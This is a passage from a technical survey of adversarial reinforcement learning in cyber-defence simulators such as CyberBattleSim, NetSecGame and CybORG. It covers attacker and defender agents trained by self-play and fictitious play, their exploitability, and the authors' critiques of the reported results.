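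New addresses did not hurt attackers in that study, but they did in another simulator, NetSecGame. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained attackers on five versions of one network that differed only in their addresses, and tested them on a sixth. Attackers whose observations and actions contained the actual addresses did much worse on the sixth, while those that worked with abstract descriptions of the machines kept much more of their performance. The two results are consistent because Li and colleagues had left addresses out of red's observations.

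Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, used a modified CyberBattleSim to train a red agent that considers one source node and one target node at a time, so its neural network stays the same size whatever the size of the graph. They generated 500 computer networks of 50 to 100 nodes, discarded the 100 with the fewest usable connections, and regularly switched the network and red's starting point during training. The trained agents found about 80% of the attack paths in new networks within 1,500 steps. *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025) still describes current attackers as needing retraining for each network and attributes this to their fixed lists of inputs and outputs.

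Training on many networks varies red's surroundings but not its opponents. Terranova and colleagues penalise red for conspicuous behaviour, such as failed or repeated exploits, which gives it a reason to be careful. But the penalties are fixed, so red learns to avoid the behaviour the designers listed rather than whatever a particular defender would notice.

### Adding a defender that learns

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) adds a trainable blue agent to CyberBattleSim. It uses the ToyCTF network, which has ten nodes including red's starting point. Blue can reimage a node, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. It observes which nodes red has infected and the state of every firewall rule and service, which is far more than the CAGE defenders observe.

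Blue's reward at each step is the negative of red's last reward, so blue can never score above zero. If blue's actions reduce network availability below 60%, blue also loses 5,000 points. The game is zero-sum apart from that penalty.

Kunz and colleagues first compared ways to reward invalid actions, which the agents chose often. Their program replaced each invalid action with a random valid one. When red also lost a point for the invalid choice, it learned to use only actions that were always valid, never tried to connect to another node, and scored 0. When it kept whatever reward the replacement earned, it scored 283. When every invalid choice earned zero, it scored 359, so they used this rule from then on.

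They trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 300,000 steps each. An episode lasted up to 2,000 steps, so a run could contain as few as 150 full episodes. There were three arrangements:

- Red trained alone, in a network with no defender.
- Blue trained alone, against a red agent that picked valid actions at random.
- Red and blue trained together, both with the same algorithm, taking turns in the same network.

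The first attempt at joint training failed. Red scored 6 points both against its blue partner and with no defender, so its low score was not evidence of a good defence. A red agent choosing actions at random had scored 61.2 in far shorter episodes. The failure came from the availability rule, which ended the episode when blue shut down too much of the network. Blue did this repeatedly early in training, and each time red went back to the start. By the time blue had learned to avoid this, red had never practised the later stages of an attack, and blue could easily stop its attacks.

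Kunz and colleagues then kept the 5,000-point penalty but let the episode continue. The new red agent scored 96.4 against the defender it had trained with and 309.7 in an undefended network, about the same as the 320.2 scored by the agent trained without a defender.

The availability rule also distorts their one test of a trained attacker against a defender that doesn't learn. The PPO attacker's score fell from 320.2 with no defender to 72.6 against a defender that acted at random. This drop reflects shorter episodes, not good defence, because the random defender broke the availability rule after an average of 140 steps and lost the episode, with a score of −5,072.6.

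### Scores against other opponents

The main results come from running trained agents against opponents from other training runs, typically for 25 episodes, without further learning. The table shows red's average score with its 95% interval, where lower is better for blue. Kunz and colleagues did not report the two combinations marked with a dash.

| Red agent | No defender | Blue trained alone (PPO) | Blue trained jointly (PPO) |
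|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, trained alone | 320.6 ± 34.1 | 127.1 ± 52.1 | 98.5 ± 22.6 |
| PPO, trained alone | 320.2 ± 31.5 | – | 137.8 ± 51.7 |
| PPO, trained jointly | 117.9 ± 11.6 | – | 96.4 ± 17.4 |

A trained blue agent cut the A2C red agent's score by 60% if blue had trained alone and by 69% if it had trained jointly with red. Kunz and colleagues conclude that joint training makes blue better at stopping sophisticated attackers, while the benefit for red is much less obvious.

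The comparison between the two blue agents rests on the first row alone, where joint training lowered red's score by 28.6 points. If the two averages are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for this difference is

$$28.6 \pm \sqrt{52.1^2 + 22.6^2} \approx 28.6 \pm 56.8,$$

which runs from about −28 to 85. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit from joint training and also with a moderate disadvantage. Kunz and colleagues note that the jointly trained defender gave more consistent results, and the narrower interval supports this, but only for these particular trained agents.

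The intervals describe variation between episodes, not between training runs. Kunz and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each agent, and they describe saving one trained model to a file and testing it. If each entry comes from one run, a different random seed could change the result by more than the 28.6 points at issue, as it did for KEEP in CAGE 4. Joint training adds another source of variation, because both policies keep changing and the result may depend on when training stops. The next case, an intrusion-prevention game, also has self-play that does not settle.

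### What the two blue agents were trained on

The blue agent that trained alone had faced only random attacks, while the jointly trained agent had faced an attacker that improved. Any advantage of the jointly trained agent could therefore come from a stronger opponent, an opponent that adapts, or both. Training a third blue agent against a frozen copy of the trained PPO attacker would have separated these explanations. Kunz and colleagues recommend either joint training or strong attackers trained in advance, so they don't claim that adaptation is essential.

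They had begun to train agents against stronger fixed opponents, and report an early observation, without numbers, that a defender trained against a PPO attacker does well against that attacker but poorly against an A2C attacker. Foley and Highnam's specialists showed the same pattern, but with scripted opponents.

Neither blue agent had trained against A2C red, so the first row of the table is a better test than a match against a training partner. A2C red was still an easy opponent, because it had trained in an undefended network, where it never lost a node and had no reason to learn how to recover one. It also may not have been the strongest red agent available. According to CyberBattleSim's documentation, deep Q-learning agents score up to 430 in episodes of 1,500 steps, whereas A2C red scored 320.6 in 2,000. Kunz and colleagues trained attackers with the simulator's own Q-learning programs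 but saved them for later evaluation.

No one trained an attacker specifically against the frozen, jointly trained blue agent, so its worst measured result, 137.8 points conceded to PPO red, is a lower bound on what a perfect attacker could score. Trident's results suggest that a perfect attacker could score much higher.

It is even less certain whether joint training helped red, because two tables disagree. The jointly trained PPO attacker scores 309.7 against no defender in one table and 117.9 in another, although its score against its blue partner is 96.4 in both. If 309.7 is correct, red lost almost nothing by training with a defender. If 117.9 is correct, red became a much worse attacker than one trained alone, and its low score against blue is due more to its own weakness than to blue's skill. In that case, the joint defender reduced its partner's score by only 18%, compared with 57%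 for the PPO attacker trained alone.

Kunz and colleagues think blue also had an innate advantage, because red has to take certain nodes to make progress and blue always knows which nodes red has infected. With only ten nodes in the network, blue can watch those few nodes and reimage them whenever red arrives, which may work against many attackers regardless of which ones blue trained against. Kunz and colleagues expect red to do much better in a larger network with fewer such bottlenecks, or against a blue agent with less information.

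## Self-play in an intrusion-prevention game

Researchers had set learning attackers against learning defenders before Microsoft released CyberBattleSim. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in a Cyber Security Simulation* (Elderman, Pater and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with four nodes. The attacker (red) starts at one node and tries to reach valuable data on another by way of two in between. At every step, red adds a point to one type of attack on a neighbouring node, and the defender (blue) adds a point to one defence or to a node's ability to detect failed attacks. Elderman and colleagues paired six kinds of attacker with eight kinds of defender for 20,000 games at a time, and gave each pairing an average score from −1 (red wins every game) to 1 (blue wins every game). When both sides acted at random, blue won about 95% of the games, but every learning attacker beat the random defender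 almost every time. The best learning defender lost slightly more games than it won against four of the five learning attackers (−0.07 to −0.10) and beat the fifth (0.35). When two learners of the same type played each other, the win rate rose and fell throughout training as each side adapted to the other. The two defenders that used neural networks did worse than those that learned a simple table of values, which Elderman and colleagues attributed to the networks adapting slowly to a changing opponent.

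### The rules of the game

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) tried to make self-play work with neural networks in a similar game. The game also has four nodes, but red begins without knowing the network or its weak points, and has to scan a node to learn its defences. Blue knows the network but can't observe red's progress. Each node has an attack value and a defence value for each of four types of attack, plus one detection value, all between 0 and 9.

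In each round, red either scans a node or adds 1 to one of its attack values there, while blue adds 1 to a defence or detection value. If the raised attack value exceeds the matching defence value, red takes the node and discovers its neighbours. If not, blue detects the attack with probability $d/10$, where $d$ is the node's detection value. Red wins by taking the data node, and blue wins by detecting red. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the game is zero-sum.

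Suppose blue leaves a node alone with defence $v$ against some type of attack. Red then needs $v+1$ attacks of that type, and the first $v$ fail, so it gets in unnoticed with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{d}{10}\right)^{v}.$$

With a defence of 5, red's chance of getting in undetected is 59% if the detection value is 1 and 3% if it is 5. If the defence is 0, red gets in at the first attempt, however good the detection is. If the detection value is 0, a strong defence only delays red. Blue therefore needs both defence and detection, but it can allocate only one point each round.

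The game is simple to describe, but its four nodes, with nine values each, give $10^{36}$ possible states. (The paper's formula gives $10^{80}$ because it multiplies the numbers of attack and defence values where it should add them.) Because there are so many states, Hammar and Stadler used neural networks and split each decision in two. The policy picks one of 4 nodes and then one of 5 types of action, instead of choosing among 20 combined actions. They trained the networks with PPO and called the combination PPO-AR.

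### Training one side against a fixed rule

The experiments covered three set-ups, each repeated with three versions of the starting defences. Detection was weak in all three versions. In the first version, defences were strong apart from one weak spot on each node. In the second, only one of the two intermediate nodes had a weak spot, and in the third, defences were weak everywhere.

In the first set-up, red learned against a static defender that always raised the lowest defence value in the network. In the second, blue learned against a static attacker that always raised the highest attack value on any node it could see. This attacker tends to continue whatever attack it has already begun, so its next move is easy to predict. Each training run had 10,000 updates, with 2,000 rounds of play before each update. Hammar and Stadler repeated every run with five random seeds.

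The attackers' win rates settled quickly, after about 500 updates. The defenders' settled almost as quickly but varied more between seeds. Hammar and Stadler published the win rates as curves, without a table. PPO-AR did better than ordinary PPO in all three versions of the defences, and PPO did better than REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. The size of PPO's lead over REINFORCE surprised the researchers, who suspected that the settings, which all three methods shared, were wrong for REINFORCE. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how far PPO would outperform a well-tuned REINFORCE.

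The trained policies were simple. Red scanned the neighbouring nodes, attacked the weak spot it found, and then did the same to the data node. Blue strengthened the data node, patched weak spots, and exploited the static attacker's predictability to defend the place it would attack next. Each side nearly always chose the same action in a given situation. This is expected in theory, since a single agent in a fixed environment can do as well as possible without acting at random, but such predictability leaves the agent open to an opponent that adapts.

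### Training both sides at once

In the third set-up, both sides updated their policies after every batch of games. Hammar and Stadler expected this to be unstable, because an agent can adjust so closely to its current opponent that its policy stops working against any other. As a remedy, they added a copy of each side's policy to an opponent pool after every 50 updates and drew some training opponents from the pool. A full run stores only about 200 policies per side, so they never had to delete old policies to make room for new ones.

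The pool worked in two of the three versions. With strong starting defences, the win rates stabilised after about 1,000 updates. With weak defences everywhere, they oscillated, and the swings grew as training went on. Hammar and Stadler conclude that convergence remains a problem in self-play and that the pool is sometimes not enough. The win rates probably oscillated because weak defences everywhere give red many equally good routes, so it can switch whenever blue strengthens one.

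Unlike the policies trained against fixed rules, those from self-play gave several actions a substantial probability in the same situation. Hammar and Stadler consider them more general for this reason. The argument is sound in principle, as the invented game at the start showed, but they did not test it. They never ran a defender from self-play against an attacker from another run, or trained a dedicated opponent against it. A steady win rate between two training partners is also weak evidence of skill, since both may play well or both may have stopped improving.

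### Why two learners are unstable

A fixed opponent keeps the learning problem stable, but when red also learns, each of its updates changes the environment in which blue is learning. Each agent's latest update therefore improves its play against a version of the other that has since changed.

The invented game from the beginning shows how this can produce growing swings. Red escalates with probability $p$ and otherwise exploits the server again, and blue waits with probability $q$ and otherwise restores it. Red's expected points are

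$$u(p,q) = 2 - p - 2q + 3pq,$$

and the equilibrium is at $p = 2/3$, $q = 1/3$. Suppose that after every batch of games, each side moves its probability a little in the direction that would have paid off against the opponent it just met. With a step size of $\eta$, the updates are

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta(3q - 1), \qquad q \leftarrow q - \eta(3p - 2).$$

Putting these into the squared distance from the equilibrium shows that each round of updates multiplies the squared distance by $1 + 9\eta^2$. This factor is always greater than 1, so the two policies spiral away from the equilibrium until a probability reaches 0 or 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from it doubles about every 16 rounds. A smaller $\eta$ slows the spiral but does not stop it.

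Real training is more complicated, so this calculation doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the network with weak defences, but it does suggest a remedy. Neither policy ever settles, but each policy's average over a full circle is close to the equilibrium. An opponent pool uses this only in part. It varies the opponents an agent meets in training, but the final agent is still the latest policy, which could be anywhere on the circle. Fictitious play returns the average policy instead.

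### Choosing when to respond

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, used this method and made the game much simpler to learn. Blue's seven responses now come in a fixed order, from cancelling user certificates to blocking all traffic from outside, and at every step Blue either uses the next one or waits. Red decides only when to start an intrusion and when to break it off. Problems in which the only choice is when to act are called optimal stopping problems.

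Red knows everything, including blue's past actions and the alerts it received. Blue observes only the number of alerts from its intrusion-prevention system, weighted by priority, and uses them to update its belief $b$, the probability that an intrusion is under way. When blue uses one of its $l$ remaining responses, it gains $20/l$ points during an intrusion and loses $2/l$ points otherwise. Blue also loses 1 point for every step it waits during an intrusion.

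The expected immediate reward for responding is therefore $(22b - 2)/l$, and for waiting it is $-b$. The advantage of responding grows with $b$, which suggests that blue should wait while its belief is low and respond once it is high enough. Hammar and Stadler prove that, whatever strategy red uses, some best response for blue has exactly this form:

$$\text{respond} \iff b \ge \alpha_l, \qquad \alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_7.$$

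The proof assumes that more alerts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which ensures that the prospect of future rewards doesn't reverse the order. The thresholds rise as blue uses up its responses, so blocking all traffic requires the most certainty.

Red's best response also has thresholds, provided that blue's probability of responding never falls as its belief that there is an intrusion rises, and that blue always responds when it is certain. Red should start an intrusion only if the probability that blue will respond is below one threshold, and stop it if that probability is above another. Red has two thresholds for each number of responses blue has left, so its strategy consists of 14 numbers, compared with seven for blue's.

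### The T-FP algorithm

Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, T-FP, is fictitious play over these thresholds. It works as follows:

1. Each side starts with random thresholds.
2. T-FP holds red's strategy fixed and searches for the thresholds that do best against it. It makes 50 small adjustments, each based on simulated games.
3. It does the same for red against blue's strategy.
4. It adds both new sets of thresholds to a store. Each side's strategy is now a random draw from all the sets it has stored.
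5. It estimates how much each side could still gain by switching to a best response, and returns to step 2 until the sum is small.

The search in steps 2 and 3 moves all the thresholds at once. It shifts each one up or down by an amount $c$, with the directions $\Delta_k = \pm 1$ chosen at random, and plays simulated games with these shifts and with the opposite ones. If $J$ is the score, the estimated slope for threshold $k$ is

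$$g_k = \frac{J(\theta + c\Delta) - J(\theta - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_k}.$$

Each adjustment needs only two scores, however many thresholds there are, so it takes little computation. The sum in step 5 is the exploitability of the pair of strategies.

### Measurements from an emulated network

The simulator drew its alerts from two probability distributions, one fitted to alert counts from quiet periods and the other to counts from intrusions. Hammar and Stadler measured these counts on an emulated network of 31 components, including application servers and a gateway, which ran in software containers on a single machine. Simulated clients used the services throughout, and during an intrusion red chose at random from 25 attack commands. The measurements cover 23,000 steps of 30 seconds, or about eight days. The data almost completely supported the assumption behind the threshold theorem.

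Only the alerts came from measurement, while the points and the chance that a response ends the intrusion were settings of the game. After every round of T-FP, Hammar and Stadler played 500 games in the simulator and 5 on the emulated network, and the learned strategies did almost as well on the network. The similar results are good evidence that the fitted distributions were accurate, but they are a lenient test of the defender because the same network, clients and attack commands had supplied the measurements.

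### Results against an attacker that adapts

Over 500 rounds of T-FP, the exploitability of the two strategies fell to a small value in all four training runs, so the strategies were close to an equilibrium. Both were randomized, as in the earlier study. Hammar and Stadler write that the learned defender responds less readily the more responses it has left, but the order of the thresholds in their theorem implies the opposite. They describe the result as expected, so one of the two statements is probably a slip.

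Two fixed rules served as baselines for the learned defender. One responded to every alert, and the other responded whenever the intrusion-prevention system had dropped 100 packets. As red learned, the reward of both rules fell, while the learned defender's rose. Red trained only against the learned defender, so the rules did worse because red became a stronger attacker in general, not because it learned their particular weaknesses. An attacker trained against the rules would presumably have lowered their reward further.

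The study has no corresponding test against a static attacker, so it doesn't show whether blue, like the optimal mixture in the invented game, does less well against a predictable opponent in exchange for being hard to exploit. It also has no test against a held-out attacker. *The MAL Simulator* reports such a test for defenders that did not train by self-play. All of their returns dropped significantly against an unfamiliar attacker trained with reinforcement learning, possibly because it preferred a path with fewer observable steps. The defender with the best average return still kept its lead.

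T-FP approached the equilibrium much faster than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a general method that trains neural networks and does not use thresholds. This speed depends on a very simple model, which covers when the players act but not which action they choose, as Hammar and Stadler acknowledge. Red can't switch to a different target when blue protects one, and in the 2020 game self-play was least stable in the version where red had the most such options.

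### Revising the model of the attacker

An equilibrium strategy may not be optimal in practice if the model behind it is wrong about how often attacks succeed or how far ahead red plans. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give NotPetya as an example of a wrong model. When this malware spread in 2017, security researchers first mistook it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. Its purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed an effective response.

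Their method, Conjectural Online Learning (COL), lets each side revise its model during the game. The game is again one of timing, but now the state is the number of servers red has taken, and blue can either wait or recover all of them, which interrupts service. Blue has a list of candidate models, each with a probability. At every step it

1. counts the latest alerts and raises the probability of the candidates that predicted them best;
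2. draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities;
3. works out what red would do if that candidate were true;
4. simulates its own options a few steps ahead, and takes the best one.

Hammar and colleagues prove that if the true situation stays fixed, the probabilities concentrate on the candidates that come closest to predicting what blue observes, even if the true model is not a candidate. The same group's tree-search defender for CAGE 2 has no such guarantee for an attacker outside its assumed distribution. The new guarantee requires that every alert count that can occur has nonzero probability under at least one candidate, and the best candidate may still predict poorly. The bound on how far blue's play falls short of the optimum also assumes that the chosen candidate predicts the game correctly over the steps blue simulates, so it gives no assurance when blue has badly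 misjudged red.

In simulation, when blue was unsure which of two planning horizons red used, it identified the right one after five steps. In another test, every attack succeeded, but blue's candidate models only allowed for success rates from 0 to 80%. Blue's probabilities still concentrated on the best-fitting candidates. Blue's losses grew with the error in its model of either red's planning horizon or the number of clients on the network. When the number of clients changed at every step, blue's probabilities never settled.

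These experiments also show what happens in a game of this kind without averaging. When red and blue repeatedly learned best responses to each other's latest strategy, blue's expected loss went up and down without settling, as the two sides cycled through the same strategies. The simplicity of the game was therefore not enough to make self-play stable. Hammar and colleagues also measured how long each method took to converge:

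| Method | What it converges to | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against a fixed attacker | Best response to that attacker | 9 |
| COL, 2 candidates | Best play given the best-fitting model | 7 |
| COL, 4 planning horizons and 192 models | Best play given the best-fitting model | 195 |
| NFSP | Nearly reaches an equilibrium | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | Nearly reaches an equilibrium | about 4,800 |
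| Repeated best responses | Does not converge | – |

The first row shows why fixed opponents are attractive, since learning to beat one took about a hundredth of the time that NFSP needed to come near an equilibrium. The comparison with COL is less direct. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that COL converges faster than reinforcement learning, but Hammar and colleagues caution that the methods aim at different solutions and make different assumptions about what each side knows.

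The final test ran on an emulated network of 64 servers, where blue could block the address behind an alert. Red attacked at every step and never changed its behaviour, but the pattern of alerts changed halfway through. Ordinary clients set off high-priority alerts 5% of the time before the change and 30% afterwards, which matched the attacker's earlier rate. Hammar and colleagues compared COL with two fixed settings of Snort, a widely used intrusion-prevention system. Blocking traffic only on high-priority alerts stopped few clients, while blocking it on medium-priority alerts stopped more of the attacker's traffic. COL was among the best both at letting clients through and at stopping the attacker. However, its list of candidates contained both alert patterns, so blue only had to recognise a change that its designers had specified in advance.

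## Fictitious play in CybORG: how exploitable the agents remain

Hammar and Stadler made fictitious play computationally feasible by letting each side choose only when to act. McDonald, in a 2023 master's thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, kept CybORG's separate attack and defence actions and shrank the network instead. McDonald, Li and Al Mallah (2024) later published the work as a journal article, *Finding the Optimal Security Policies for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, which repeats the claim that fictitious play gradually reached near-optimal behaviour. In the thesis, McDonald also froze the best agents after training and trained new opponents only to beat them, a test that the studies by Hammar and Stadler and by Kunz and colleagues lacked.

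### The reduced game

The network has a user subnet and an operations subnet. Red starts with one user machine, which blue can't clean. The two sides compete for five others: three user machines, an operations host and the operational server. A game lasts 12 steps.

The points are those of CAGE 2. Red earns everything blue loses, including the point for each restore, so the game is zero-sum.

Red's fastest attack takes eight steps. It finds the user machines, scans one, exploits it and escalates its privileges there, which reveals the addresses in the operations subnet. It then scans the server, exploits it, escalates its privileges and disrupts it. If blue never responds, red disrupts the server five times for 50 points and earns about 6 more for controlling it.

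Blue gets an alert when red scans or exploits a machine, but has to analyse the machine to find out whether red has gained full privileges. Red observes nearly everything that matters to it, because it notices when it loses access. Both sides know how many steps remain. They choose their actions at the same time, but the simulator carries out blue's first.

The public version of CybORG accepted actions only from the agent in training and generated the opponent's moves itself. McDonald changed it to accept an action from each side and to return separate observations.

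### The training procedure

A neural network can learn to imitate the average opponent that fictitious play calls for, but a single network may imitate a large mixture badly. McDonald therefore stored every past agent and drew opponents from the store. To find a good blue agent, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Create a red and a blue agent that act at random, and put each in its own side's pool.
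2. Create a new blue agent and train it with PPO. Before each game, draw its opponent from the whole red pool, with equal probability for every member. Blue does not know which one it is facing.
3. When blue's average score has not improved for three updates in a row, freeze the agent and add it to the blue pool.
4. Create a new red agent and train it as a best response. It plays 90% of its games against the newest blue agent and 10% against blue agents drawn at random from the pool.
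5. Add this red agent to the red pool and return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one generation, and McDonald ran 100 generations. The 10% in step 4 keeps the new red agent competent in situations that the newest blue agent never lets it reach. McDonald then repeated the procedure with the sides swapped, so each new red agent trained against the whole blue pool and a new blue agent learned to beat it.

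Step 4 corrects blue's mistakes. Suppose no red agent has attacked the operations host, so no blue agent has learned to defend it. Eventually a new red agent finds that the host is undefended. Every later blue agent trains against that attacker and learns that a remove action is enough to protect the host, so attacking it no longer benefits red.

Each PPO update used 5,120 games. McDonald chose such large batches because red often has to take three correct actions in a row before it receives any reward. With 19 actions to choose from, an agent acting at random would pick a particular sequence of three once in 6,859 attempts on average.

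Unlike textbook fictitious play, McDonald's procedure returns individual agents, and the thesis tests only those. Hammar and Stadler's algorithm instead played a strategy drawn at random from all those it had stored.

### The cycle at the server

The first-generation blue agent trained against an opponent that acted at random. Because such an opponent almost never breaks in, blue learned never to restore anything, and it conceded an average of 0.02 points to it. The red agent trained against this blue agent scored 56.20, close to the maximum.

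Over the next generations, the agents went through the strategic cycle that the invented game at the start of the report imitates. It begins when red has just exploited the server but does not yet have full privileges. Early red agents always escalated. New blue agents learned to restore the server at once, which made the escalation fail because blue's action takes effect first. The next red agents exploited the server again at every step, which kept their access and forced blue to take the penalty for a restore each time. Blue can respond by waiting, which makes escalating work again.

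Once the pools held enough examples of each strategy, new agents stopped committing to a single strategy. In one recorded game between the best blue and red agents, red had broken into the server with four steps left. Blue then had a 91% probability of restoring the server, while red had an 80% probability of escalating and a 19% probability of exploiting again.

A smaller version of the cycle appeared on the user machines. They are worth little in themselves, but red has to escalate its privileges on one of them to find the server, so blue sometimes restores one to delay the attack. Red sometimes responds by leaving the machine it has just taken and attacking another.

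An agent trained this way doesn't need to randomise, because a fixed pool of opponents is a fixed environment. The most likely reason it still does is that the pool contains opponents of each kind in proportions that make several actions about equally good, so PPO's updates don't push any probability strongly towards 0 or 1. If so, the probabilities an agent ends up with depend partly on chance during training.

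### Are the probabilities right?

The game is small enough to check one case by hand. Suppose that red has limited access to the server with two steps left, that every exploit and escalation works, and that the points from user machines don't depend on what happens next. On the last step a new exploit is worthless, so red escalates, and blue loses 1 point whether it restores or not. Working backwards gives red's total from the server over both steps, according to what each side does on the first of them:

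| | Blue waits | Blue restores |
|---|---|---|
| Red escalates | 2 | 1 |
| Red exploits again | 1 | 2 |

Each side should choose at random with equal probability, which earns red 1.5 points on average. When this situation arises in McDonald's recorded games, the best red agent exploits again with probability 98.8%, and the best blue agent restores with probability 84.7%. A blue agent that always waits would hold this red agent to about 1.0 point, and a red agent that always exploits again would earn about 1.85 points against this blue agent.

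The blue agent that McDonald later trained against the best red agent found this weakness. In the same situation, its probability of restoring was close to zero, and red wasted the step. McDonald concludes that the agents distribute their probabilities correctly at the key decision points. The agents clearly learned which actions to mix, but in this case the proportions were well off.

On the last step, the agents played sensibly. Red escalated with 97% probability, and blue, which gains nothing from a restore at that point, restored with 15% probability.

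### The worst opponent in the pool

McDonald first tested the stored agents against each other. Every blue agent played 50 games against each red agent, and its worst case was the highest average score any red agent achieved against it. The best blue agent, from generation 82, conceded an average of 5.39 points in its worst case. McDonald tested the red agents the same way, and the best of them, from generation 72, averaged at least 3.97 points against every stored blue agent.

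The blue agents' worst cases fell steeply in the first few generations and slowly after that, and by generation 80 most new agents were close to the best. The red agents' worst cases stayed within a range of about two points and improved only slightly. McDonald explains that randomising adds little for red, because an agent can score well by going straight for the server, and that red's training more often got stuck on a mediocre policy.

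The thesis defines an agent's relative exploitability as the gap between it and the best agent, so the best agent always scores zero. The measure can therefore show that later agents improved on earlier ones, but not how far the best agent is from optimal play.

The worst case against a pool also tends to understate the damage an opponent could do. If $u(\beta,\rho)$ is the number of points red policy ρ scores against blue policy β, then

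$$\max_{\rho\,\in\,\text{pool}} u(\beta,\rho) \;\le\; \max_{\rho} u(\beta,\rho),$$

because the right-hand side includes every red policy and the left-hand side only the hundred or so that happen to exist. A pool could contain a thousand agents that all neglect the same attack.

The measured figure can also be too high, because it is the highest of about a hundred averages, each over only 50 games, and a red agent that got lucky can raise it. Picking the blue agent with the lowest worst-case figure favours one whose opponents were unlucky.

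### Opponents trained from scratch

In the second test, McDonald froze the two best agents and made four separate attempts to train a dedicated opponent against each. Each attempt ran for 100 updates, or 512,000 games, whereas no agent in the main procedure had needed more than 62 updates.

The dedicated red agent reached 5.36 points against the best blue agent, 0.03 less than in the pool test. McDonald mistakenly describes this as 0.03 more, but the difference is well within the noise. The dedicated blue agent held the best red agent to 3.97, the same as in the pool test.

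Finally, McDonald had each pair of agents play 1,000 games. The table gives red's average score. "Fictitious play" means the best agent from the 100 generations.

| | Red: fictitious play | Red: dedicated | Red: random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: fictitious play | 4.79 | 5.38 | 0.03 |
| Blue: dedicated | 4.02 | 4.98 | 0.03 |
| Blue: random | 15.43 | 12.24 | 4.06 |

The two best agents average a score of 4.79 against each other, and a dedicated opponent shifts that score in its own favour by only 0.6 to 0.8 points. By comparison, the first blue agent conceded 56 points to a red agent trained against it, and dedicated attackers also inflicted much larger losses on the CAGE 4 defenders.

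The recorded games show how the dedicated opponents gained their advantage. Against the best blue agent, the dedicated red agent acted much less randomly and played the best reply to blue's most likely action in each situation. The dedicated blue agent learned that, of two captured user machines, red would probably escalate privileges on the one it had captured second (91% probability), and it restored that machine on the same step. In the recorded game, red reached the server two steps later than against the other blue agent.

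Specialising made performance against other opponents worse. The dedicated red agent scored about 3 points less against a random blue agent than the red agent from fictitious play did. McDonald expects the dedicated agents to be much more exploitable. This is likely, since they are predictable, but McDonald did not train any agents against them.

### Why the figures are only lower bounds

The two tests agree closely, but this is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent tests would be. Step 4 of the procedure had already trained a red agent mainly against the generation-82 blue agent, and that red agent was in the pool. The dedicated red agent used the same algorithm, network size and settings, and played 100% of its games against that blue agent instead of 90%. If PPO tends to miss some kind of attack in this game, it probably missed it both times.

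Trained attackers do sometimes miss a defender's weaknesses. Trident's trained language model, for example, did far more damage to KEEP than a PPO attacker had. The dedicated red agent probably missed much less here, because a game with 12 steps and five contested machines leaves far less room for hidden weaknesses. Still, a perfect red agent would score at least as much as the dedicated one did, and nobody knows how much more.

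Even the measured scores show that the two agents are not at an equilibrium. McDonald treats the 5.39 and the 3.97 as two different optimal scores, one for each side, and says that a difference is to be expected. But a zero-sum game has a single value, so the gap between the two scores is the sum of the two agents' exploitabilities, as in the invented game. With the scores from the 1,000-game matches,

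$$\text{expl}(\beta) + \text{expl}(\rho) \;\gtrsim\; 5.38 - 4.02 = 1.36,$$

which is more than a quarter of the average score between the two agents. Nothing in the thesis shows how much of the 1.36 points belongs to each side.

A single network may be unable to close the whole gap. Each agent reacts only to its current observation, but the guarantee of a common value assumes players who can remember the game so far or who draw a whole strategy at random before it starts. McDonald did not test drawing one of the stored agents at random for each game, which would meet the second condition and is also the approach recommended in the theory of fictitious play.

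The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2023) warns that near-optimal policies are hard to find even in simple adversarial games, and this result supports that. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) aims for the equilibrium directly, training agents in a further developed version of CybORG by modelling both sides' payoffs in each state and looking for actions that are best responses to each other. It describes the resulting policies as theoretically stable against all adversaries. That is true of an exact equilibrium, but a neural network only approximates one, so these agents need the dedicated-opponent test as much as McDonald's do.

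### What good play exposed about the simulator

McDonald saw the trained agents partly as a way to inspect the simulator. If an agent that plays well does something no human analyst would do, the scenario probably rewards something unrealistic.

Blue never had a reason to prefer the analyse action, because the alerts it received automatically were enough to decide when to restore a machine, and analysing one takes a step during which red keeps attacking. Blue occasionally chose analyse in the recorded games, but only as one of several interchangeable ways to wait. Only six of blue's 16 actions made any difference: restoring each of the five machines, and removing red from the operations host.

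Removing red from the other machines almost never worked. McDonald suspects a fault in CybORG or in the changes made for two-sided play, and argues that the agents learned to play the game as it was. This is fair for the test of fictitious play, but these failures limit how far the results apply to defence in general. A reliable remove would give blue an alternative to the one-point restore with no penalty, and the cycle at the server might then look quite different.

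The cycle also depends on how the simulator handles time. Exploiting a machine it already controls makes sense for red only because both sides act in the same step and blue's action comes first. The fixed end matters too, because on the last step blue can let red take full control of the server without any extra penalty. In a real intrusion, the two sides don't take turns and don't both know when it will end. McDonald ranks the fixed number of discrete steps as the worst of the simulator's abstractions.

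*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) makes a different criticism of CybORG, that it lacks some of the actions human defenders have. Adding them would make it more realistic, but the unused analyse action suggests that a new action will change blue's behaviour only if the scenario makes it worth taking a step to use.

### Cost, scale and transfer

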